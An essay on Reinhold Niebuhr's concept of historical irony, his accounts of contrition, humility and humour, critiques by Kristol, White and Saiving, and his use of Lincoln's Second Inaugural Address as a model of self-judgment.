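# Contrition, humility and institutional self-criticism as escapes from historical irony

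## Niebuhr's idea of irony and how awareness ends it

Historical irony, as the American Protestant theologian Reinhold Niebuhr used the term, is a failure that looks accidental but comes from an unnoticed flaw in the virtue, strength, security or wisdom of whoever fails. By the late 1940s, Niebuhr's readers included historians and diplomats as well as clergy. He set out the idea in *The Irony of American History* (1952), a book about the United States at the start of the Cold War that grew out of two lecture series. He gave the first in May 1949 at Westminster College in Fulton, Missouri. According to Erwin's *The Theological Vision of Reinhold Niebuhr's The Irony of American History*, news came that same week that the Soviet blockade of Berlin would end. By the second series, in January 1951, American troops were fighting in Korea. Niebuhr took the American side against the Soviet Union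 without much hesitation, but it worried him that Americans believed their country to be innocent just as it became the most powerful on earth. He made irony the book's framework very late. Erwin traces the change to a letter Niebuhr wrote about two months before publication, when most of the text already existed. That may be why he defines irony carefully in the preface and the last chapter but uses the word more loosely in between.

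### What makes a failure ironic

For Niebuhr, an incongruity on its own is merely funny, and it becomes ironic when a closer look reveals a hidden connection between its two halves. He lists four patterns: virtue becomes vice through a hidden defect in the virtue, strength becomes weakness because it has made its owner vain, security becomes insecurity because people rely on it too much, and wisdom becomes folly because the wise do not know its limits.

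In principle, Niebuhr calls a failure ironic only if the strength people trusted helped to cause it. For example, the owners of a warehouse might buy an excellent lock and, trusting it, dismiss the night watchman, after which thieves come in through the roof. The quality of the lock made the building unsafe by making the owners too confident. Niebuhr says a wise man's ignorance of some subject is ironic only if it comes from his pretension to wisdom. Likewise, a fall that follows pride is ironic only if the pride helped to cause it. The pattern also runs the other way, when people whom others despise succeed through the very qualities that earned them contempt. In everyday usage, people apply the word much more loosely, to almost any surprising reversal. Marty (1984), in *Irony (fig.) and (lit.) in Modern American Religion*, quotes a definition by the historian Gene Wise that keeps Niebuhr's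 condition: the consequences of an act contradict the intention, and the main cause of the gap "lies in the actor himself".

Niebuhr calls the flaw pretension, a claim to more virtue, wisdom or power than one has. People usually make such claims without noticing.

Niebuhr does not always meet his own standard for irony. One of his leading examples is that the United States was less able to get its way at the height of its strength than in its infancy. He explains this by saying that the stage of history had grown faster than the country had. But a large world can also frustrate a country that is modest about its power, and that would not be ironic. The example is ironic only if Americans took on things they could not control because they thought they could manage history. Niebuhr believed they had, and Erwin reports that he came to see the stalemate in Korea this way. This is still a causal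 claim, and it needs evidence in each case.

### Why awareness matters

Niebuhr contrasts irony with pathos, which is suffering that nobody caused, and with tragedy, in which someone knowingly does evil or sacrifices one good for another. A flood that ruins a warehouse is a case of pathos. If the owners leave a fire exit unlocked so that workers can escape, knowing that thieves may use it, their choice has the structure of tragedy. Awareness ends neither, because the flood's victims have nothing to correct and the owners already knew what they were doing.

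Irony differs on exactly this point. Irving Kristol, reviewing the book in Partisan Review (1952), observed that of the three categories only irony "functions practically". Someone who discovers an ironic situation has something to do about it. Niebuhr's argument goes like this:

1. A pretension does its damage while the agent (the person, nation or other body that acts) does not notice it. Owners who knew that they were overrating the lock would have kept the watchman, or else dismissed him as a deliberate gamble.
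2. When the agent discovers its own part in the failure, the flaw is no longer unconscious, and so the situation is no longer ironic.
3. The agent then goes one of two ways. It may abate the pretension, which means that it actually stops claiming or doing what the pretension led it to claim or do. Niebuhr calls this contrition. Or it may insist more fiercely than before on its own virtue, to the point, he writes, "where irony turns into pure evil". Hardening is a convenient name for this response.

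Awareness ends irony almost by definition, because irony requires an unconscious weakness. But people may be no better off, since the weakness and the damage it caused may both remain. The claim that awareness leads either to contrition or to hardening, by contrast, is about how people and nations behave, and it could be false.

Niebuhr is inconsistent about whether awareness always ends irony. In the preface, he writes that an ironic situation "must dissolve" once people see their complicity in it. In the last chapter, he writes only that consciousness of irony "tends to dissolve it", which is a much easier claim to defend.

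### A nation accused of injustice

Niebuhr's example is a nation accused of injustice. Suppose a rich and powerful country presses a poorer ally to rearm faster than the ally can afford. The powerful country pays for most of the common defence, and its officials sincerely think the request is fair. When the ally's newspapers call their country a bully and an empire, the officials are baffled, because they have tried to act justly.

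They may attribute the accusation to malice and so come to hate the accuser. They may decide that human affairs are hopelessly confused and that nothing they do will please anyone, a mood Niebuhr calls despair. Or they may look for what he calls a "covert relation" between the charge and the facts. Here they would find it in their own confidence, because they were so sure of being fair that they never asked how the demand would burden the ally.

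The charge of empire may still be wrong. Niebuhr thought many of the accusations against the United States were unjust, above all the Marxist one that its wealth proved its guilt. But he also thought an accusation can be false as stated and still arise partly from the conduct of the accused. So the country can be contrite without pleading guilty as charged, though it has to admit the part it did play and stop treating its own sense of fairness as proof that its demands are fair.

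The example also helps explain why someone who had really seen a vanity would defend it harder, a puzzle raised by the preface, where hardening comes after the agent has had "some realization" of its hidden vanity. The nation that turns to hatred in the last chapter knows that there is a gap between its intentions and its reputation, but not that it helped to create the gap. Hardening seems to come most naturally from being aware of an incongruity without being aware of one's own complicity in it.

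Soviet communism, Niebuhr's chief case of hardening, probably falls somewhere in between. He describes communists trying ever more desperately to prove that their tyranny was democracy and their imperialism universal peace. They would not have tried so hard if they had no sense that these claims were false.

### Seeing the flaw and carrying on

It seems an agent could see its flaw clearly, make no fuss about it, and carry on as before. Niebuhr's term for this would depend on why the agent carries on.

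Suppose the warehouse owners now know that they overrated the lock. They still hire no watchman, because they want the money for something they think matters more, and they accept that the next theft will be partly their fault. This is a small tragedy in Niebuhr's sense, since they knowingly accept an evil for the sake of a good. *Niebuhr on Christianity and Tragedy*, in First Things, quotes a passage that fits this reading, in which the truly tragic hero of war enters it "with a full understanding of its dark, unconscious sources".

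If they instead carry on because the insurer bears the loss, and do not care who else suffers, they resemble the moral cynics whom Niebuhr described in *The Children of Light and the Children of Darkness* (1944), people who "know no law beyond their will and interest". He granted that cynics have a kind of wisdom, because they understand the strength of self-interest, which idealists underestimate in themselves as well as in their enemies. This suggests that an idealist who discovers the self-interest in his own ideals may become a cynic, a possibility that the 1952 preface does not discuss. The irony would then have ended, but he would be worse, even without the fury that Niebuhr associates with hardening.

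Suppose, finally, that the owners fully intend to hire a watchman but never do. They are not contrite, because they have given nothing up. But they are not insisting on their virtue either, and they have neither made a tragic choice nor turned cynical. Niebuhr's scheme has no place for such people, although they must be very common. One could reply that they have not truly understood their part in the failure, and perhaps they haven't. But if every failure to change counts as a failure to see, no case could be evidence against the claim that seeing leads to change. It is better to treat contrition and hardening as two strong tendencies, and to ask separately what an agent knows and what it has stopped doing.

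Contrition requires a nation to give up its pretensions, but it can be compatible with continuing the same policies. Niebuhr wanted the United States to go on using its power. "We take, and must continue to take, morally hazardous actions," he writes. But he wanted Americans to stop believing that a nation can use power with perfect disinterestedness, and to stop being complacent about how interest and passion corrupt its use.

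This makes a contrite government hard to tell from a polite but cynical one. Kristol raised a similar worry in his review, complaining that after so elaborate an exercise, Niebuhr's political outlook was pretty much that of Americans for Democratic Action, a liberal organisation that nobody regarded as an embodiment of "Christian realism". If humility changes only the tone in which a government does what it would have done anyway, Kristol has a point. For Niebuhr's argument to hold, a government with a working awareness of its limits must sometimes act differently. An essay on the book in the London Review of Books identifies two possible examples in it. A country that wants to keep its power must use it with restraint, and nations ought not to be judges in their own cause. An outsider could look for both in a government's conduct.

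### Who can see the irony

People in an ironic situation do not experience it as ironic, so an observer has to recognize the irony, and Niebuhr thinks few observers can. The observer must be critical without being hostile. An enemy will not admit that there was any virtue to go wrong and sees only villainy or a good joke, while an admirer discounts the vanity and sees bad luck. Participants mostly miss the irony because they admire themselves, though Niebuhr allows that a very self-critical person might see it, and that individuals can stand back far enough to observe the irony of their own nation. His literary example is Don Quixote, who does not know that his imitation of chivalry is absurd, though Cervantes helps the reader see it.

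The observer may be reading irony into history. In his Partisan Review notice, Kristol objected that irony, like tragedy, is a concept from the theatre, where an author has composed the plot. He argued that unless we assume history has a plot, nobody can say whether a run of events is ironic or just senseless. Niebuhr had anticipated this objection, and himself compared history to the ink blots of a Rorschach test. He answered that some readings distort the facts or seize on mere coincidence. One politician, for example, had compared the number of people under communist rule in 1932 and in 1950 and blamed the increase on the New Deal.

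That answer seems good enough for single cases. It is an ordinary causal question whether the owners dismissed the watchman because they trusted the lock, and letters or witnesses might settle it. Kristol's objection has more force against Niebuhr's larger thesis that evil in human history is consistently ironic, which he rested on Christian faith in a divine judge. Many secular readers accepted his analysis without sharing that faith.

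Another worry is that the ironic outlook can harm the person who holds it. The historian Hayden White, whom Marty discusses, linked irony to the scepticism and pessimism of modern historical writing and wanted to be rid of it. Marty grants that an observer who looks down on the people in the story can become cynical about their actions and passive about his own. He adopts the historian Richard Reinitz's remedy of "humane irony", which means keeping some sympathy for people who had to act. This matches Niebuhr's ban on hostility, which also has a practical basis, since a critic who allows the other side no virtue gives it an excuse to stop listening.

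### Why nations rarely see their own

Niebuhr gives three reasons why nations find this harder than individuals do. The first is that nations have "only inchoate organs of self-criticism", by which he means whatever lets a community see and judge its own conduct. A nation has no conscience unless some of its members supply one, and loyalty makes them reluctant to do so. In a 1932 passage quoted in the London Review of Books essay, Niebuhr argued that patriotism is a real form of altruism, and that its fervour can almost completely destroy the citizen's critical attitude to the nation. He concluded that "the unselfishness of individuals makes for the selfishness of nations".

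A hostile enemy makes it harder for a country to see its own faults. The United States faced an opponent even more self-righteous than itself, and many of that opponent's charges were false. A country busy refuting false charges is less able to consider true ones. It is also tempted to answer in kind. Niebuhr thought this was how a frantic anti-communism could come to share communism's hateful temper while rejecting its entire creed.

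The pressure of events also makes irony hard to see. Tolstoy wrote his ironic account of Napoleon's invasion of Russia long after the war, and Niebuhr doubts that Tolstoy could have imagined it during the fighting or that his readers could have borne it then. But Niebuhr thinks this obstacle can be overcome, and his example is Abraham Lincoln, who could see the pretence on his own side while leading it in a civil war.

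Wars end and enemies sometimes go away, but a community without organs of self-criticism lacks them in peacetime as well. On the other hand, "inchoate" means half-formed, and people can deliberately build up what is half-formed. Four questions help to judge whether they have done so in a given government, hospital or company:

1. Who could see the flaw? It may have been a member of the organisation, an outsider, or nobody until the damage was done. If somebody did see it, it matters whether that person was critical without being hostile, and whether anyone with power was listening.
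2. Did the agent admit its part? Regret that something went wrong is not enough, and neither is a complaint about unfair critics. Both are compatible with seeing the incongruity and missing one's own share in it.
3. What did it give up? The answer should be a claim that the agent no longer makes or a thing that it no longer does. Owners who sincerely intend to hire a watchman have so far given up nothing.
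4. Who could check? An agent that certifies its own contrition is judging its own case, which is where pretension is hardest to notice. Someone whom the agent does not command has to be able to find out whether the watchman is there.

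## Contrition, humility and humour in Niebuhr's thought

An agent can feel very bad about a failure without being contrite in Niebuhr's sense. For example, a newspaper editor prints a story accusing a local builder of fraud. She did not call him first, because she is famous for spotting liars and was sure he was one. The story is false, and he loses his business.

### What contrition adds to feeling bad

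The editor may regret what happened to the builder, much as she would if a flood had ruined him. Such regret requires no responsibility, and Niebuhr says that pathos, where nobody is to blame, does not warrant contrition. She may be ashamed because rival papers are laughing at her, in which case she would feel fine if nobody had found out. Or she may feel guilty because she knows she should have telephoned, and sleep badly for a month. Guilt is closer to contrition, since she admits that she did wrong, but she may still trust her instincts as much as ever and blame the mistake on a tiring week.

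To be contrite, she has to give up the nose. She stops treating her hunches as evidence, and next time she telephones.

Niebuhr does not compare these feelings one by one, but in some of his sermons he explains why guilt about an act falls short. In *Discerning the Signs of the Times*, Niebuhr (1946) observes that people can take comfort from condemning what they did yesterday, because they assume that if they can see the action was wrong, their judgment today must be sound. "We may judge our sins but we do not judge ourselves as sinners," he writes. The editor might write a moving column about her mistake, and readers might praise her honesty. She could easily come away trusting her instincts more than before.

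This is probably one reason he ties contrition to abatement. Feelings pass, and people are poor judges of their own motives. Niebuhr thought that we rarely deceive others without also deceiving ourselves, so our motives often feel honest by the time we act on them. It is easier, even for the editor, to establish whether the editor now makes the call.

In the preface to the 1952 book, Niebuhr equates contrition with an abatement of the pretension, writing that the abatement "means contrition". In the last chapter he treats contrition as an experience and the abatement as a change that goes with it. The second version is better, because people can abate a pretension without being contrite. If a newspaper's lawyers forbid the editor to print anything unchecked, she will telephone to check, though she may think the lawyers are fools. A defeated country likewise claims less power because it has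 less. So an outsider who sees no abatement can rule out contrition, but seeing abatement is not enough to confirm it.

### Humility in one's own case

Humility is a working awareness that one's knowledge, virtue and power are limited, and it would have made the editor telephone in the first place. Niebuhr thought people need it most when they judge their own case.

Niebuhr begins his argument with mistakes about the weather, such as a fisherman misreading the sky, which self-interest probably does not prompt. Self-interest often does prompt mistakes when people judge a rival, an ally or their own government. Niebuhr's example is a woman who underrates a rival's beauty. A course in aesthetics would not help her, because ignorance is not her main problem. He thought such errors mix ignorance with a dishonesty of which people are only partly conscious: "We know and yet we do not know how dishonest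 we are."

Such errors tend to favour the person who makes them, so humility requires people to adjust their view of themselves as well as doubt it. Two flatmates might each sincerely believe that they do 60 per cent of the washing-up. At least one of them is wrong, and neither can tell from his own sincerity whether he is. If their errors were random, each would only need to be less sure of the figure. Because of the bias, each should also lower it.

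Niebuhr overstates the political version when he writes, "A too confident sense of justice always leads to injustice." A judge, for example, may be entirely confident in freeing an innocent prisoner. A couple of sentences later, Niebuhr says only that just men and nations "may easily" find events refuting their moral pretensions. He has in mind a nation too sure of its fairness to ask how its demand would burden its ally. Because such a nation is powerful, others cannot make it listen. He quotes an unnamed European statesman who believed that American idealism did prevent gross abuses of power, but feared that Europeans would be "too impotent to correct you when you are wrong" and Americans too idealistic to correct themselves.

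The rearmament of West Germany was Niebuhr's example of how to avoid this. He thought Washington had pushed for it too hastily and paid too little attention to dangers that Europeans could see. But European fears alone might have kept West Germany out of the common defence. The two sides compromised, and he considered the result better than what either had wanted.

That outcome did not depend on the Americans becoming humble, because they had allies strong enough to object. Niebuhr would have agreed. He lists three ways in which democracies make power serve justice: they distribute it, they expose it to social and moral review, and they cultivate inner religious and moral checks on its use. Humility belongs to the third. He thought that nobody could do much about the distribution of power between nations, but he had some hope for review, and he welcomed the United Nations as a place where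 even the strongest democracy had to defend its policies before world opinion. He therefore never expected humility to be enough on its own, since it makes a government readier to listen to criticism but others still have to offer that criticism.

### Acting without clean hands

Niebuhr thought it was a serious mistake for a person who takes all this seriously to conclude that he has no right to act against anyone. His 1946 essay "Anger and Forgiveness" shows why he thought humility was compatible with morally hazardous action.

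The Stoic philosopher Epictetus advised people who had been wronged to reflect that the wrongdoer believes he is doing his duty. Niebuhr considered this good advice for a quarrel between two honest people, but he asked his readers to imagine offering it to a Pole in a German concentration camp. He thought the proper attitude toward real evil was anger. He was just as impatient with "high-minded people" who had argued, early in the war, that their own side was too tainted to resist the Nazis. On his account, comparatively just people won all the decencies in history while sharing some of the corruption they fought, so a rule that only the innocent may resist evil would forbid everyone from resisting it.

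Niebuhr thought humility was needed more after the enemy was beaten. While the danger lasts, scruples tempt people to shirk their duty, but after victory people lose those scruples, just when they would be useful. The victors divide the world into peace-loving nations and the rest, forgetting that some citizens of the defeated country resisted its government at closer quarters than any foreigner did. They draw boundaries to suit themselves and call the result just punishment. A humble victor would have fought as hard but would settle for more moderate terms.

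This partly answers Kristol's complaint that Niebuhr's elaborate ideas made no difference to his politics. It is also rather convenient for governments, because it puts off most of the restraint until after the war, when they may already have done a great deal that they cannot undo.

Niebuhr closes the 1952 book with four attitudes he thought a country could keep even in a struggle with an enemy it had little in common with. The first is awe at the vastness of the historical drama in which both sides are caught up. The second is modesty about the virtue, wisdom and power available to them. He had a good example of its absence in the victors of the Second World War, who encouraged Japan to adopt a constitution committing it to permanent defencelessness and within five years were asking it to rearm as their ally. The third is contrition about the "common human frailties and foibles" that underlie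 both the enemy's cruelty and one's own vanity. The fourth is gratitude for the mercy that God promises to those who humble themselves.

Contrition is vaguer here than in the editor's case. A government could regularly profess sorrow over human frailty without giving up anything in particular. Contrition in the stricter sense requires sorrow over a specific wrong and the specific pretension behind it.

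Gratitude helps explain why some agents harden. Someone who expects no mercy has a strong reason to admit nothing. Crisis Magazine's *Neibuhr and Now* reads the preface to mean that recognising an irony leads to hardening if the world contains no possibility of forgiveness. Niebuhr does not quite say this there, but it fits the sermons, where he describes the joy of people who know they are forgiven and can stop pretending to be better than they are.

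Niebuhr also had a practical argument for the four attitudes. He called them prerequisites for saving American civilisation because he thought hatred and vainglory would blind the country to the dangers of the struggle. Vain countries have sometimes won wars, so his claim cannot be a law of history. But the argument should interest even a government that does not value contrition for its own sake.

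### "Humour and Faith"

Niebuhr thought that contrition can begin with a joke at one's own expense. His essay "Humour and Faith", also in the 1946 collection, takes its text from the second Psalm, in which God laughs at the kings of the earth. (Niebuhr calls this the only place in the Bible where God laughs, though Psalms 37 and 59 also have him laughing.)

Niebuhr begins by saying that humour and faith are both responses to incongruity. Humour deals with minor incongruities, while faith deals with those that threaten the meaning of a whole life, above all the fact that a creature who can contemplate the universe is also a speck in it and will soon die. Both depend on the ability to step back and look at oneself from outside.

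Niebuhr says that a proud man slipping on the ice is funny and a boy slipping is not, because we feel that the man's fall is a fair rebuke to his dignity. In his account, we laugh when two things that clash turn out to fit together on another level. This is very close to the definition of irony he published six years later, except that the proud man's dignity need not have caused his fall.

Niebuhr argues that when we laugh at another person's fault, such as a colleague's vanity, we both judge it and forgive it. We would not laugh if we thought the vanity perfectly proper, or if we took it very seriously. But laughter can combine judgment and mercy only while little is at stake. Parents laugh at a small child's jealous conceits. If they are still laughing when the jealousy grows into something worse, they are either indulging or mocking the child.

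Laughter at serious evil turns bitter and is usually ineffective. Some people, Niebuhr recalls, had thought they could laugh Hitler and Mussolini out of court. He grants that *Don Quixote* contributed to the decline of feudalism, and that wit has helped slaves keep their self-respect. But wit did not free them, and he thought laughter alone had never destroyed a great seat of power. Showing both justice and mercy toward a grave wrong requires somebody to suffer. A parent who punishes a child also suffers from the punishment, and Christians believe God suffered on the cross.

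Niebuhr says that children learn to laugh at themselves at about five or six, when they become a little less self-absorbed. A person who finds her own pretensions funny has already stepped back far enough to see them, so he calls this ability "the prelude to the sense of contrition". The editor might begin by noticing how ridiculous it is for a grown woman to believe in a magic nose. But the builder has still lost his business, and if she is telling the story for laughs at dinner a year later, her laughter has become a way of not caring. *Niebuhr v. Sin*, Time's notice of the book, quotes his phrase for this halfway position, "the no-man's-land between cynicism and contrition".

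Niebuhr ends the essay on the subject of death, with a story about a soldier who asked his sergeant not to let a small comrade go into battle ahead of him, because the man wasn't big enough to stop the bullet meant for him. Everyone roared with laughter. The small man died the next day, and his comrades felt a little ashamed. Niebuhr concludes that when laughter reaches the ultimate questions, it must give way to either faith or despair.

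This is the weakest step in the essay. The joke may have been wanted only to help frightened men through the hours before a battle, and it may have done that. Plenty of people also seem to face death with neither faith nor despair. Niebuhr's narrower claim about wrongdoing does not depend on this step. The editor's amusement at her vanity does not help the builder, whatever she believes about God.

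Niebuhr changed his account of God's laughter between 1946 and 1952. In the 1946 essay it is derision, "pure judgment" with no geniality. In the last chapter of the 1952 book, the divine judge laughs at human pretensions "without being hostile to human aspirations", and his judgment turns into mercy if people moderate their pretensions. Niebuhr now gives God the critical but not hostile attitude that he requires of anyone who hopes to detect irony. A nation that could hear this kind of laughter could keep its hopes for justice and would only have to stop claiming that it had already fulfilled them.

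Niebuhr doubted that nations could hear laughter from heaven. He wrote that "collective man" tends to lack a sense of humour, and traced this to the same weakness that makes communities poor at criticising themselves. He thought communists were the worst case, since no such laughter could penetrate their "liturgy of moral self-appreciation", but he found American idealism humourless too. Citizens can joke about their own country, but this doesn't mean their government shares their sense of humour.

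### Does contrition need God?

The editor who felt better for condemning herself was acting as her own judge. Niebuhr thought that a whole culture can do the same. Its members measure its conduct by its highest ideals, find that it has sometimes fallen short, and take the high standard as further proof of its virtue, without judging the ideals themselves. He concluded that contrition requires a judge who stands above the culture's ideals, and that people can know such a judge only by faith.

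Niebuhr did not think human critics could fill the position, because they have their own interests and can be fooled. He liked St Paul's remark that it was a very small thing to be judged by men, and he drew two lessons from it. We should not be proud when others approve of us, because they may have believed our pretences. We also should not give way whenever they disapprove, because a whole community can be wrong, and people have often found the courage to defy a tyrant by appealing to God.

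Many of Niebuhr's admirers accepted his analysis without his theology. The historian Arthur Schlesinger Jr., who had read most of the 1952 book in draft, recalled in *Forgetting Reinhold Niebuhr* (2005) that many of his generation understood original sin, the Christian doctrine that all human beings are inwardly corrupt, as a metaphor. It explained Hitler and Stalin to people who had grown up believing in human perfectibility, and they could use it without believing in Adam. Niebuhr gave them some encouragement when he admitted in 1960, in a passage Schlesinger quotes, that he had made a mistake in emphasising the term so much. It offended even his realistic friends, he wrote, "though our interpretations of the human situation are identical."

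The philosopher Morton White mocked some of Niebuhr's liberal admirers as "atheists for Niebuhr". In *Original Sin, Natural Law, and Politics*, a 1956 Partisan Review essay, White suggested that they admired Niebuhr's political judgment and praised his theory of human nature as its source, but would not praise the theology on which the theory rested. He admired them for drawing the line somewhere, "but certainly not for their consistency." White did not share Niebuhr's faith, and thought Niebuhr had learned the dangers of limiting political freedom by watching Stalin, Hitler, Mussolini and Franco. He also pointed out that Niebuhr had held the same doctrine of man when he was a socialist.

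White (1959), in *Religion, Politics, and the Higher Learning*, also argued that the parts of a religion grow together, so nobody can accept only its insight into human nature and remain seriously religious. But he conceded that the connection is not logical, and that a person can accept much of Christian ethics without the theology. The atheists for Niebuhr are therefore in a better position than White's joke suggests. They are inconsistent only if they claim to be religious, or if they think that only theology supports the theory of human nature. White himself had shown that experience could support it.

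Neither White nor Schlesinger spelled out who would take God's place as judge. The obvious candidates are other people, and Niebuhr's own examples make a good case for them. The Europeans who worried about German rearmament had interests and fears of their own, but these differed from the American ones, so the Europeans could see what the Americans had missed. An outside critic who has his own interests can still be useful, often simply because he does not share the interests of those he criticizes.

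Other people are not an adequate check on an agent if they all belong to the same culture, or if he listens only to those who approve. Niebuhr is right about that, and it is useful to believe that even everyone alive might be mistaken. But an atheist can believe this too, by remembering how often whole societies have been wrong. Believers also have trouble finding out what God thinks. Schlesinger observed that George W. Bush and Pope John Paul II, both devout men, disagreed about the Iraq war and capital punishment. In practice, a believer also has to ask other people whether he has mistaken his own wishes for God's will.

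Niebuhr conceded that religion as such is no cure for pride, that Christians have often made God the ally of their party, and that secular idealists have sometimes shown more charity than the faithful. The theologian Schubert Ogden agreed with much of what Niebuhr said about revelation, but objected in *Niebuhr on Revelation* that Niebuhr's arguments tend to veer into "a self-serving apologetic" that claims too much for Christianity. The objection seems fair here. People have to believe in God to know themselves as sinners before God, but seeing their own part in a wrong and giving up the pretension behind it requires a critic they cannot easily dismiss, who for some people is God.

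### Whether pride is everyone's chief fault

Most of this advice assumes that people think too much of themselves. In 1960 Valerie Saiving, who taught religion at Hobart and William Smith Colleges, argued that theologians had generalised from men. According to Religion Dispatches' *A Feminine Complaint Against Theologians*, Time reported on her essay, "The Human Situation: A Feminine View", with the suggestion that modern theology be labelled "FOR MEN ONLY". Judith Plaskow, a feminist theologian who also criticised Niebuhr's account of sin, later reprinted the essay in *Womanspirit Rising*, an anthology she edited with Carol Christ.

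Saiving took Niebuhr as a leading example of a theologian who treated pride and the will to power as the basic human sins. She thought these sins fitted men much better than women. In a passage quoted in Scriptorium Daily's *(How) Do Women Sin?*, she lists temptations she considered more typical of women, including triviality, distractability and "dependence on others for one's own self-definition". She argued that a woman may fail by having too little self, though she did not think these temptations were exclusive to women or the only ones they face.

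If she is right, preaching humility can do harm. A woman who has deferred to her husband for twenty years may begin to suspect that her own opinions count. If she then hears a sermon against self-assertion, she is being told that this suspicion is a sin. Her husband, who needs the sermon, may think it applies to her and not to him.

Reformed Journal's *Was Rosa Parks Proud* (2006) tests the idea on Rosa Parks, the black seamstress who refused to give up her bus seat in Montgomery, Alabama, in December 1955. Parks acted on her conviction that she deserved dignity and respect, which many white people at the time would have called uppity. Niebuhr's scheme can account for this case, because Parks claimed only what was due to her and so showed no pretension, unlike those who thought they were entitled to her seat.

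People who claim too little are a harder case for Niebuhr, but he did consider them. His 1952 book contrasts the pride that overestimates human power with the sloth that refuses the responsibilities of freedom. He says that sloth usually tempts the weak, and cites the servant in the parable who buried his only talent, a sum of money, in the ground. He also warns of "the moral hazards of success". Wealth, power and wisdom incline people to overvalue their achievements, so the successful have more need of warnings against pride. The book's stress on pride suited its audience, the most powerful nation on earth.

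This answers part of the objection. Niebuhr's principles imply that advice about humility should depend on how much power the listener has. But he never worked out what to say to the weak, and "sloth" is a poor name for what Saiving described. The servant in the parable was free to invest his talent. A woman whose family punishes her whenever she shows any ambition has not been lazy. Calling her condition a sin blames her for what others did, and she may need encouragement, money or legal help before she needs repentance.

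The test Niebuhr applies to Epictetus also counts against his own view. He bases forgiveness on "the mutuality of guilt" that finally produced the evil. This is humane advice for a victorious army, but for the Pole in the concentration camp it is hardly better than what Epictetus offered.

Niebuhr did not exempt the weak altogether, because he thought that people who suffer from the arrogance of others tend to regard it as a vice peculiar to their oppressors and fail to notice its roots in themselves. If they later gain power, they are unprepared for its temptations. Feminist theologians have since faced a related problem. In *Rethinking Feminist Theologies of Sin in Light of White Women's Racist Violence* (2023), Megan McCabe returns to Saiving's account with the wrongs of white women in view. The same woman could defer to her husband and tyrannise her black maid, so a sermon on humility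 would be bad for her in her marriage even though she badly needed it in her treatment of the maid.

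## Lincoln's Second Inaugural Address as Niebuhr's model

Abraham Lincoln was Niebuhr's best evidence that a leader can judge his own side in the middle of a struggle. In the last chapter of the 1952 book, Niebuhr calls Lincoln's attitude "almost a perfect model" of staying loyal to a free civilisation while keeping "some religious vantage point over the struggle". He had admired Lincoln since his childhood in Lincoln, Illinois, but he drew the model from a single speech, the *Second Inaugural Address*.

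Lincoln gave his Second Inaugural Address in Washington on 4 March 1865, five weeks before the main Confederate army surrendered. Christian History's *War and the Will of God* repeats the usual estimate that the war killed 620,000 men. Voters had re-elected Lincoln in November, and on 31 January the House of Representatives had passed the Thirteenth Amendment, which would abolish slavery once enough states ratified it. Morel (2015) writes in *Of Justice and Mercy in Abraham Lincoln's Second Inaugural Address* that most Americans expected at least an outline of how Lincoln meant to govern the defeated South. Nearly all of the roughly 700-word address was about the past.

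### The address, passage by passage

Lincoln starts cautiously for a man who is winning. He calls the progress of the Union armies "reasonably satisfactory" and declines to predict anything.

Lincoln then goes back to 1861. He says both sides disliked war, but one was ready to start a war to break up the nation, while the other "would accept war rather than let it perish". Although he describes the two sides in parallel clauses, he still thinks that the Confederates started the war and that the Union was right to fight it.

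Lincoln next says that one eighth of the population were slaves, and that everyone knew slavery was "somehow, the cause of the war". The rebels wanted to extend it, he says, while the government claimed no right to do more than stop it spreading. He seems to offer this in the government's defence, but it is also the first hint of an admission, because it means the government had been willing to leave millions of people enslaved. He had said as much in his first inaugural address, as the National Park Service's *With Malice Toward None* notes.

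The self-judgment becomes more open when Lincoln says that neither side expected the war to last so long or slavery to end with it. "Each looked for an easier triumph," he says. Marty points out in his lecture *The War-Time Lincoln and the Ironic Tradition in America* (2000) that the North had 20 million white citizens to the Confederacy's 5 million, and most of the industry. Many Northerners cheered when the fighting began. This comes close to Niebuhr's pattern, in which strength becomes weakness by making its owner vain.

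Lincoln goes on to say that both sides "read the same Bible, and pray to the same God". A month earlier the Confederate president, Jefferson Davis, had told an audience in Richmond that God would "abase the arrogance of our enemies". Northern clergy had been just as sure that they knew God's will. When a group from Chicago urged Lincoln to free the slaves in 1862, he replied that if God was revealing his will on a matter so closely connected with the president's duty, one might suppose he would reveal it to the president.

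Lincoln then condemns slavery, saying it may seem strange that anyone should "dare to ask a just God's assistance" in living off the sweat of other men's faces. But he adds at once, "let us judge not that we be not judged". Niebuhr read the condemnation as resolve and the scripture as a reservation about the person judging. The reservation could be only politeness. In 1864 Lincoln had written to a Baptist society that Southern clergymen who sought Christian support for slavery had insulted God "far more than did Satan", and had then reminded himself not to judge, although, as Marty remarks, he had just done so.

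The 1865 version is more than courtesy because Lincoln goes on to blame his own side too. He asks his listeners to suppose that "American Slavery" was an offence that God now wills to remove, and that God gave "to both North and South, this terrible war" as the penalty. Morel notices that Lincoln speaks of North and South as two parties only here, where he is dividing the blame between them. This is the harshest self-judgment in the speech. Lincoln more or less had to put it as a supposition, since a president who claimed to know why God had sent the war would be guilty of the pretension he was criticising.

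Lincoln hopes and prays that the war will end soon. But he says God's judgments will still be just if it continues until it has consumed all the wealth from 250 years of unpaid labour, and until every drop of blood drawn by the lash "shall be paid by another drawn with the sword". Morel finds some mercy in this, because four years of war is a light punishment by that reckoning. The passage also expresses a rather frightening resolve, since it gives people a reason to endure any amount of further killing.

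The belief that God sent the war could also easily become an excuse. The men who ran it might feel no more responsible than the victims of a flood, and Niebuhr would then have to call their situation pathos. Lincoln sometimes talked this way, as when he told a Kentucky editor in 1864 that "events have controlled me". But in September of that year he wrote to Eliza Gurney, a Quaker, that "we must work earnestly in the best light He gives us", and Marty concludes that Lincoln never stopped thinking of himself as an agent. The last sentence of the address supports Marty's conclusion, because it lists things to do.

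The last sentence of Lincoln's address combines charity with resolve. He asks for "malice toward none" and "charity for all", but also for "firmness in the right", and he urges his listeners to "finish the work we are in", which in March 1865 meant first of all beating the Confederate army. He limits even this firmness, asking them to be firm only "as God gives us to see the right". Niebuhr thought that people could not learn such charity from copybook maxims and that it had to come from a contrite heart.

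### How people took it

Frederick Douglass, who had escaped slavery and become the most famous black abolitionist, was in the crowd. In *Life and Times of Frederick Douglass*, he recalls that the address sounded "more like a sermon than a state paper". He clapped, but saw "expressions of widely different emotion" on the faces around him. Newspapers disagreed too. Morel reports that one in Washington said the final paragraph deserved to be printed in gold, while one in New York complained that the president had offered a divided nation neither wisdom nor hope.

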